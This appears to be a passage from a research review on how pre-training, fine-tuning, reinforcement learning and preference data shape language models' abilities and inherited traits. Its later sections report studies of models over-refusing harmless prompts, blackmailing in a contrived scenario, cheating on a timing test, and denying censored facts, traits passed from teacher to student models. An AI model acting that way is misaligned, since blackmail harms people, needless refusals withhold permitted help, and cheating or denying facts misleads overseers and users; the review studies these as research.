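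On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made single attempts more reliable but left pass@128 unchanged, as expected if training only elicits abilities the model already has. On longer problems, the result depended on which problems were used for training. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, and the gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. Post-training can therefore teach a model to combine steps in ways it could not before, even with many attempts.

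The model still needed to see basic problems from a setting during pre-training. In a second experiment, pre-training covered one setting, such as animals in a zoo, at every level of difficulty, but covered a second setting only with two-operation problems. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning on both settings failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1%, or about 100 million of the 10 billion tokens, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations.

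Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Mid-training with a little reinforcement learning was the most reliable on a single attempt at problems of that length. Using most of the budget for reinforcement learning after some mid-training worked better on longer problems, where it beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. One stage could partly replace the other on familiar problems, but less so on new ones.

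### One example, or random rewards

Reinforcement learning sometimes seems to need almost no data. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem can match training on thousands, and concludes that the reasoning ability is "already buried in the base model". The model attempts that problem many times and gets a reward each time, so it receives more than one piece of information, but a single problem can still hardly teach it much mathematics.

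The effect depends on the model and the task. Wang and colleagues note that the method does little for Llama in mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that one problem was enough for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on kinds of task they already handled well, but that neither improved much on difficult logic puzzles. The fit between model and task seems to matter more than the model family.

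The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse. Random rewards contain no information about which attempts were right, so the gain must come from the model, the prompts or the algorithm.

One proposed explanation is clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a probability and may favour responses the model already tends to give, such as Qwen's reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects this and proposes that stronger models produce fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. A third explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test questions.

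#### Test questions in Qwen's training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, had models continue each test question from its first part. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question about divisors. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word when given the first 60%.

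| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5's advantage disappears on the last two tests, which were released after it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, which is hard to explain unless the questions had leaked into its training data.

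Leaked test questions may account for some of the gap in LIMO's swap of starting models, because Qwen1.5 came out within months of the 2024 AIME and was less likely to have trained on its questions. Qwen2.5-7B completed four of the 30 questions, which are worth 13 points. That is well short of the 47-point gap, although a model with 32 billion parameters may have memorised more. LIMO's 44.6% on the 2025 contest also suggests that leakage explains only part of its success. Leakage has less effect on comparisons between tuning sets on one Qwen model, because every version starts with the same memorised questions.

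Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards brought steady gains, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. They conclude that leakage is the main reason random rewards appeared to work. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such rewards push Qwen2.5 towards retrieving stored answers. Wu and colleagues also found that a chat template badly lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only restored the score it had without the template.

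### The same rewards at different checkpoints

But leakage is only part of the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies the same reinforcement learning to OLMo-2 7B at different points in its training. The problems are synthetic arithmetic in the style of GSM8K, so memorised answers cannot help. The table gives average gains in percentage points.

| Checkpoint | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
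|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training, 34 billion tokens | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pre-training, 3,896 billion tokens | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | not compared here | 26.8 |

At the end of pre-training, the model solved only 2.5% of the problems, but 500 training steps with correct rewards raised this to about 82%. The early checkpoint barely improved under the same training. Broad pre-training, mostly on web text, had therefore made the model able to learn the task even though it still failed almost all the problems. This supports the strong reading of the hypothesis more than most Qwen results do, because the model gained this ability before mid-training.

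Random rewards worked only after mid-training had begun, and even then unreliably. Four of the eight runs from the first mid-training checkpoint reached 59% to 77.5%, and these four accounted for most of the average gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints had an average gain above 10 points.

The researchers also held the training responses fixed. They collected one set of responses from the model at the end of pre-training and another from early in mid-training, gave the responses random rewards, and trained both versions of the model on each set, with 16 runs per combination.

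| Source of the responses | Model trained on them | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-trained version gained more on average, even though the responses and rewards were identical. Its advantage therefore cannot come from making better attempts during training, which is the explanation *Exploration vs Exploitation* would suggest. The best scores should be treated with more caution than the averages, because picking the best of 16 random runs still uses the correct answers.

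In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs from a later mid-training checkpoint, the score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version contained any mathematics to learn from, so the successful runs must have drawn on something the model already had. The researchers raise the possibility that this was only a more reliable way of producing answers.

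### Theory on which data suit each stage

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* uses a mathematical model to explain why each training stage benefits from different data. In this model, diverse and balanced pre-training data create hidden abilities that later training can activate. Supervised fine-tuning works best with a few well-chosen, challenging examples, because too many can weaken the structure that pre-training built. Reinforcement learning keeps improving with more data, provided the tasks are not too hard for the language model.

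The predictions about pre-training and reinforcement learning fit the experiments well. Akter and colleagues found the largest gains from variety in pre-training, and Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed problems the base model could occasionally solve. The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. When Akter and colleagues doubled the amount of varied, uneven tuning data for one model, its average score barely changed and its mathematics score fell from 28.4 to 23.5. Tuning the same model on only the examples with very long answers gave a mathematics score of 61.0. But scores in the OpenThoughts project kept rising up to 1.2 million long traces, so more tuning data may do harm mainly when the added examples are worse.

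## Preference data: quantity, quality and source

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy responses, while preference tuning trains it on pairs of responses to the same prompt to favour the kind marked as better. The better response in a pair can still be poor, so researchers can use such pairs to test whether a model improves only by copying good content.

### How a model learns from pairs

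The older method has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, which gives a response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *R*(*x*, *y*), by reducing

−log σ(*R*(*x*, *y*_c) − *R*(*x*, *y*_r)).

Here *y*_c is the chosen response, *y*_r is the rejected one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. Training then adjusts the language model so that its own responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, although the feedback now often comes from another model. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

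*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The loss on one pair is

−log σ(β log [π_θ(*y*_c | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_c | *x*)] − β log [π_θ(*y*_r | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_r | *x*)]),

where π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the scale. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the chosen response's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss to 0.626. Halving the chosen response's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth lowers it by exactly the same amount, because only the difference counts. A model can therefore learn from a pair while becoming less likely to write the chosen response.

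### Fourteen data sets under one method

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, applied DPO to Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with 14 different sets of preference pairs. The table gives some of the results. Knowledge is the MMLU score, truthfulness is the score on a test of common misconceptions, and the average also includes reasoning, programming and safety.

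| Preference data | Pairs | Knowledge | Truthfulness | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 (user votes) | 34,269 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| StackExchange (web votes) | 500,000 | 55.7 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer (human ratings) | 9,270 | 55.2 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF (human choices) | 158,530 | 54.7 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
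| UltraFeedback (model ratings) | 60,908 | 55.3 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The knowledge score stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 with all 14 preference datasets, as the knowledge claim predicts. The other scores depended heavily on the source of the preference pairs, and the largest datasets did not give the best results.

Changing the rest of the recipe one part at a time had smaller effects. Replacing DPO with PPO on UltraFeedback raised the average from 61.0 to 62.2. Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised it to 62.8, and adding mathematics and programming prompts lowered it to 62.4. Prompts mattered more when the goal was to improve on a single benchmark. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%.

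For the comparison with PPO, Ivison and colleagues cut the larger sets to 60,908 pairs, which also tests the effect of quantity within a single source. The average under DPO fell from 57.8 to 56.7 for StackExchange, from 59.2 to 58.4 for Nectar, and from 58.1 to 57.8 for HH-RLHF. Each doubling of the data raised the average by only about 0.2 to 0.5 points. But StackExchange's truthfulness score fell from 67.4 to 56.2, which gains on other tests partly offset in the average. These are single runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

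### New prompts or more responses

A developer can enlarge a preference set by adding prompts or by adding pairs of responses to the same prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on Tülu 2's successor, compares the two methods. Adding unique prompts noticeably raised scores on several tests. Recombining the responses to 64,000 prompts into 383,000 pairs left the average score about the same and slightly lowered the scores on GSM8K and two other tests.

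Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that variety also helps when training reward models on mathematics. They compared sets of equal size, such as five solutions to each of 11,000 questions and 40 solutions to each of an eighth of those questions. The sets with more questions produced reward models that were better at picking correct answers.

The continuing gains from new prompts fit poorly with the view that preference tuning only moves a model towards one general manner of answering, since 64,000 prompts should be plenty for that. But the gains don't prove that the model is learning new abilities, because each kind of prompt may bring out a different existing skill. The evidence for new prompts is also mixed. In *Tulu 3*, prompts left out of supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than prompts already used there, but when the prompts came from real users' conversations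 with ChatGPT, the reused ones alone beat a mixture of reused and new ones.

Two other results from the same experiments favour elicitation. Including the model's own responses in the pairs worked better than using only other models' responses, so comparisons seem to help most when they include text the model would write. Pairs built for mathematics or programming did not improve scores on the tests they targeted, while similar pairs for following instructions did. The choice of judge hardly mattered, as the resulting averages ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3 when five different models marked responses to the same 10,000 prompts.

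#### A plateau under reinforcement learning

Hou and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter chat model with PPO on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose throughout training, but scores on tests such as MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly and then levelled off. With a fixed reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the trained model grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters.

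When the researchers sampled several responses and let the reward model pick the best, scores rose considerably more than they did after training. The model could therefore produce better answers, but training had not made them reliable, so what looks like early saturation of an existing ability was not the model's limit. Hou and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward model may explain this, in which case the plateau reflects the limit of the training signal rather than of the model. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that overall performance even fell when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes the drop to a scarcity of good prompts.

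### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that the difference in quality between two paired responses can improve a model even if both are worse than the model's own. They first tested this on a countable trait, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average.

| Training data | Headings per response afterwards |
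|---|---|
| Supervised: copy responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Pairs: 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| Pairs: 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
| Pairs: 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |

The supervised model's outputs became more like its examples. The model trained to prefer responses with three headings over those with two went on to use far more headings than any response in its data, so it had learned to add headings rather than to match a particular number.

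For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues took the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B and replaced its preference data. The original pairs came from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o had labeled them at a cost of about $10,000. The new pairs came from two small models of the same family, and the larger model's response was always labeled as better.

| Source of the pairs | GSM8K: chosen model | GSM8K: Tülu afterwards | MATH: chosen model | MATH: Tülu afterwards | Tülu's average on 11 tests |
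|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | | 76.0 | | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 39.6 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | | 84.2 | | 42.6 | 63.0 |

Preference data from the best pair of small models matched the original data. This isn't a pure case of weak supervision, because Qwen 2.5 3B scored twice as high as Tülu on MATH and could have supplied better solutions to learn from. The first Qwen pair gives much clearer evidence on GSM8K. The model that supplied the chosen responses scored almost ten points below Tülu, yet Tülu gained 3.8 points, which imitation can hardly explain. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the chosen responses from another weak set lowered its average on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised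 it to 64.5.

A larger quality gap between the two responses helped, though the gains levelled off once the gap reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. But tuning Tülu to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 72B over those from the 32B or 14B version made it worse, and the probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were better than its own.

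#### Does a direction have to be elicitation?

If weak pairs contain no solutions better than the model's own, it is natural to conclude that they bring out something the model already had. Geng and colleagues' own mathematics shows why this doesn't follow automatically. They study a simple classifier whose accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the correct ones, θ*. Training on pairs from two teachers moves the student along **c** − **r**, where **c** and **r** are the directions of the better and the worse teacher. The part of this movement that points towards θ* is

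cos(**c**, θ*) − cos(**r**, θ*),

which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however bad both are. In high dimensions the teachers' remaining errors rarely line up with the student's. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student with an accuracy of 80%.

This student has no hidden ability to elicit. It gets closer to the right answer because thousands of comparisons contain information about that answer that neither teacher provides alone. Learning from weak pairs is therefore good evidence against copying but only moderate evidence for elicitation.

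### The same idea with stronger responses

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, applies the method to long reasoning traces. For each prompt, the chosen trace came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The table compares two ways of using this data on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on more than two million supervised examples.

| Model | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Following instructions |
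|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen traces | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Here too, training on the contrast between chosen and rejected traces helped, while training the model to copy the chosen traces did harm. But the chosen traces came from Qwen3 32B, which averages 83.2 on these tests, so they may well have contained reasoning that the smaller model lacked. DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. The Olmo team takes this as a sign that training expanded what the model can do, beyond making existing successes more reliable. That would count against the view that tuning only draws out abilities the model already has, although 32 attempts is few and each contest has only 30 problems.

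#### When the difference is mostly style

In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues reported in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* much worse results from preference data generated by single pairs of models. They kept the prompts from an existing preference set and replaced its responses. The original set, which had responses from many models, scored by a judge, raised OLMo 2 1B's average score by 4.80 points. Data from single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other small models also gained less from a single pair than from the original data.

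Their explanation starts from a trait that should not matter, such as bold type. If the chosen model shows it in a share *p*_c of its responses and the rejected model in a share *p*_r, a guesser who looks only at that trait picks the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½ |*p*_c − *p*_r|.

With shares of 90% and 30%, the guesser is right 80% of the time, and adding more data from the same two models does not change this. In the real data, a classifier using only formatting separated the two models' GSM8K answers well for one pair and perfectly for another. A model can then reduce its loss by learning to write like the larger model, with little gain in accuracy. Drawing responses from nine models, without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models tested. This fits the explanation, but Curci and colleagues did not remove the style cues directly, so the cause remains uncertain.

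Geng and colleagues, by contrast, raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0 with a single pair, slightly more than the original OLMo 2 data did. The two teams used different pairs and models of different sizes, and neither study shows which difference matters. Training settings can also reverse a result. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the Olmo 3 pairs at first lowered the accuracy of a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The pairs helped once the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among them.

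### Chat ratings, accuracy and values

The next table shows how much preference tuning changed three scores, in points, for models already trained with supervised fine-tuning. AlpacaEval 2 is a win rate decided by a model judge, so both good style and good substance raise it.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, original pairs | +20.6 | +11.4 | +3.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | +23.9 | +11.4 | +3.3 |
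| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | +21.5 | +14.5 | +2.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | +27.5 | +12.2 | +2.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | +6.7 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | +9.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

In every row, chat ratings rose most and knowledge scores changed least. Mathematics scores rose by more than ten points in the four ordinary chat models but not in the two reasoning models, which already scored above 94. Preference tuning can therefore improve accuracy more than the style claim suggests.

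Part of the gain may still come from models learning to write out their reasoning steps. Geng and colleagues found pairs in which the chosen response showed the steps and the rejected one gave only an answer. Ivison and colleagues noticed that their PPO models wrote out their reasoning far more often than their DPO models did, and suggest this as a reason for PPO's higher reasoning scores. None of these studies measured how much of the gain remains when both models reason at the same length.

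A larger gap is that these papers mostly test helpfulness and correct answers rather than values. Their closest tests to values cover common misconceptions, toxic text, and refusal of harmful requests, and none examines how a model weighs honesty against pleasing the user. The judge for the Tülu 3 pairs did rate honesty, but the developers averaged that rating with three others, including helpfulness, before choosing the better response.

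Helpfulness is a poor proxy for a model's other values. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes raised Tülu 2's instruction-following score by 6.5 points but cut its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The number of preference pairs after which a chat rating stops improving is therefore weak evidence about how many pairs a model would need to learn a value, or about which training stage that value came from.

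## Safety examples and traits inherited from the teacher

Developers mostly teach a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals. A few hundred can change how often the model refuses, but some of its other traits come from thousands of ordinary responses that seem unrelated to safety.

### LIMA's thirteen refusals

Zhou and colleagues tested what LIMA had learned from its 13 examples of full or partial refusal by giving it 30 sensitive prompts, and judged 80% of its responses safe. LIMA responded safely to six of the ten prompts with malicious intent and to 18 of the other 20. It refused outright to give a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit.

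With only ten malicious prompts, the 95% interval for the true rate of safe responses runs from about 31% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues did not tune a version without the 13 safety examples, so nobody knows how many of the safe responses those examples produced. The other 987 examples, many of them polite answers from moderated websites, may have helped too. The kind of failure is more informative than the total, because it suggests that thirteen examples may be enough to show a model what a refusal looks like, but LIMA still had trouble recognizing when a harmless-sounding request called for one.

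### A few hundred safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, did include a model tuned without safety examples. They took 20,000 random examples from Alpaca and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. These came from questions that hired workers had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful responses. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal. They tuned two sizes of LLaMA and one Falcon model, with similar results for all three.

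Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B responded unsafely to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness, as scored by another model, began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. General ability hardly changed. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model scored 77.16 with no safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000.

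The researchers also tried 50 harmless prompts that sound like harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The model with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious responses to more than half of them, a problem that measuring only harmful responses would not reveal. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the safety data contained too few harmless prompts with alarming wording. The model had apparently learned to refuse certain words and topics, a cruder rule than its developers wanted.

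Two other results help show which training stage the safe behavior comes from. Even the model without safety examples responded safely when asked for its opinion on a hateful claim, but it complied when told to write an argument for such a claim. So the model could already reject the claim, and the safety examples probably taught it to do so in response to instructions as well. This looks like elicitation, but the effect depended on how the examples were phrased. Models tuned on safety examples written as questions ("How do I break into a house?") obeyed malicious instructions more often than models tuned on the same requests written as instructions.

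Because the general data stayed at 20,000 examples, the number of safety examples and their share of the data rose together, so the experiment can't show whether 500 safety examples would be enough in a set of a million. Bianchi and colleagues also left out deliberate attempts to get around the refusals, so their curve applies only to direct requests.

*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) repeated the recipe on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that harmful responses increased notably as the number of safety examples fell. The paper's own method trains the model away from harmful responses without any refusal examples, and it reached a high level of safety with only 100 toxic prompts. The number of examples a model needs to learn a behavior evidently depends on the training method as well as the behavior. Over-refusal grew under both methods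 as the models became safer, so copying refusals can't be its only cause.

### Gemini before reinforcement learning

Another way to attribute a behaviour to a training stage is to skip the later stages and check whether the behaviour still appears. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a June 2026 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports such a test. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, gave them Gemini's supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the released versions, which had also been through the other stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning.

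| Test | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| Ethical dilemmas | Wrong decisions, and signs that the model noticed it was being tested |
| Harmful and harmless requests | Unsafe responses and needless refusals |
| Speeding up a program | Cheating on a timing test that the model could not edit |
| 50,000 anonymised user prompts | Several kinds of unwanted behaviour |

The two versions of each model behaved very similarly across the tests, which the team had not expected. The team concludes that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour. It does not extend this conclusion to other model families, and says later versions of Gemini may differ.

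The comparison separates the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning, but not from those of pre-training. Reinforcement learning could also have had an indirect effect. If an earlier model acquired a habit through reinforcement learning and then generated some of the tuning responses, a new model could learn the habit from those responses. The habit would then appear to come from supervised fine-tuning in a test that skips reinforcement learning in the new model.

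### Deleting examples and changing the teacher

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that when supervised fine-tuning gives a model a bad trait, deleting the examples that show the trait often works poorly as a remedy. The paper studied three traits that Gemini showed after supervised fine-tuning alone.

| Trait | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | The user keeps telling the model that it is wrong | Intensity from 0 to 10 |
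| Date confusion | The model summarises documents dated 2026 (800 prompts) | Share of responses that doubt it is really 2026 |
| Blackmail | In a contrived scenario, the model has a chance to blackmail someone | Share of responses in which it does |

To find the source of each trait, the team took 10,000 random prompts from the tuning data of Olmo 3, a model that showed none of the three traits. The team then tuned the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash separately on four sets of responses to these prompts. One was Olmo's original set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

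Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses and disappeared with Olmo's original ones. The prompts and starting model were the same, so the difference must come from the responses. Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's own tuning prompts to Olmo's, but the choice of teacher had little effect on it. Part of it seems to predate tuning, because Gemini showed significantly more negative emotion than Olmo's base model after both had trained on Olmo's data.

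The team next looked for the prompts that mattered most, singling out 734 where either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date and 540 where either response involved role-play. The date prompts mattered for date confusion and the role-play prompts for blackmail.

| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Present |
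| Deleted, along with the prompts | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |

Changing the teacher on 5% to 7% of the prompts removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts did almost nothing. The result is clearer for date confusion than for blackmail, because no other selection of prompts affected date confusion more than expected, while almost every change affected blackmail. Using Gemini's responses on 89 prompts, all from a safety data set and all involving a refusal, was enough to increase blackmail. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, but the results don't show that role-play is the only source.

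#### Replication with open models

Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, found the same pattern with public models. Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails nearly every time in a version of the scenario, wrote responses to 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. Conmy then tuned Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model from NVIDIA, on those responses.

| Tuning data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
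| Gemma's responses | 25.8% |
| Gemma's responses, without the 844 role-play prompts | 26.2% |
| Gemma's responses, with Qwen3.5-9B's on the role-play prompts | 8.7% |

The starting model mattered too. When Conmy tuned the base version of Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma's responses, the model blackmailed at most 1% of the time. Nemotron had already been post-trained, so its result shows that the trait can pass to a chat model but doesn't show what a base model would learn.

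Stricter filtering did little to reduce negative emotion. Conmy tuned the Qwen base model on responses from Gemma 3 27B, leaving out 1,011 in which a judge found even slight negative emotion. The tuned model's negative emotion had an average intensity of 0.68 out of 10. Combining several passes of the judge removed 1,988 responses and lowered the average to 0.63, still well above that of a control model tuned on Llama's responses. However, the student's negative emotion was much milder than Gemma's.

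A third trait was denying facts that the Chinese government censors. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of test questions, and the base version of Llama 3.2 3B denied about 1%. After tuning on Qwen's responses to the general prompts, Llama denied about 35%, even though Conmy had removed every response that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China (only four of the 20,000). Conmy then added 660 prompts about China. Llama denied 48% of the facts when Qwen answered these prompts, and about 5% when Gemma 3 27B, a more honest teacher on this subject, answered them.

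#### Why a trait survives filtering

Part of the explanation may be that filters miss mild versions of a trait, but in Conmy's experiment, removing nearly twice as many responses barely reduced the negative emotion.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes another possible explanation. A teacher that preferred owls generated number sequences, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. The effect seems to require that the teacher and student start from the same weights. It is an unlikely explanation here because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights, and Conmy's teachers and students come from different families.

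A third explanation is that the student infers what sort of assistant would have written all the responses and behaves like that assistant in new situations. If so, deleting the date prompts would still leave more than 9,000 other responses by the same assistant. Google DeepMind finds mild support for this idea but doubts that a single "Gemini" character explains everything, since the three traits behaved differently. Conmy tested one simple version, in which the student identifies as Gemma and behaves as Gemma is known to behave. Removing every response that named Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but its responses remained just as gloomy.

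The cause is still unknown. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that how models generalise from training data is an open problem, though they offer a method that identified a planted trait in a controlled data set.

### Removing, replacing and changing the author

A simple calculation shows how deleting and replacing the same examples can have such different effects. Suppose a student's date confusion is a weighted average over its training examples, where an example counts as 1 if Gemini wrote the response and 0 if it came from Olmo's data. Each of the 734 date prompts has a weight of 50, which is an invented figure, and each of the other 9,266 has a weight of 1.

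| Change to the data | Calculation | Date confusion, relative to all-Gemini data |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the date prompts | 9,266 / 9,266 | 100% |
| Use Olmo's responses on the date prompts | 9,266 / (9,266 + 36,700) | 20% |
| Use Gemini's responses on the date prompts only | 36,700 / (9,266 + 36,700) | 80% |
| Use Gemini's responses on a random half | | about 50% |

Deleting examples has no effect, however much weight they had, because Gemini wrote all the remaining ones. The last row also fits the experiment, in which date confusion rose smoothly with the share of randomly chosen Gemini responses. The blackmail result fits less well, because a small share of Gemini responses was enough to produce much of the blackmail.

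An ablation, an experiment that changes part of the training data to see what that part does, can therefore take at least three forms, each of which tests something different.

- **Removing an example** takes away both the prompt and the response. It tests whether the remaining data can produce the behaviour without that example. If the behaviour persists, the example may still have contributed to it.
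- **Replacing a response** keeps the prompt and gives the model a different behaviour to copy. It tests whether new evidence can override what the rest of the data teach.
- **Changing the author** also changes the tone, reasoning and habits of every affected response, including those that never showed the trait.

Both teams took their replacement responses from another model, so they changed both the behaviour and the model that wrote the responses. To separate these effects, a researcher could have the original teacher answer the selected prompts again until its responses no longer showed the trait. Conmy lists this kind of resampling among the experiments still to do.

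The same caution applies to the quality filters discussed earlier, most of which only delete examples.

#### Effects that do not add up

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported a different problem for ablations. Examples that have little effect on a model alone can change its behaviour once researchers add contrasting examples that do not show that behaviour. The contrast seems to help the model work out what the behaviour goes with. A weighted average like the one above would predict the opposite, since the added examples should dilute the first set. The experiments used small models and specially built data sets, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary tuning.

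Let *f*(*A*) be the rate of some behaviour after tuning on set *A*, and *f*(∅) the rate without tuning. The effects of two sets add up only if

*f*(*A* ∪ *B*) − *f*(∅) = [*f*(*A*) − *f*(∅)] + [*f*(*B*) − *f*(∅)].

In Clarke and colleagues' work, the left side can be large when both terms on the right are close to zero. In the Gemini experiments, the date prompts and the remaining prompts could each produce date confusion alone, so the right side would be larger than the left. A developer who tests subsets one at a time or inspects examples individually could miss a harmful combination in the first case and blame the wrong examples in the second.

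### Selecting a character or teaching one

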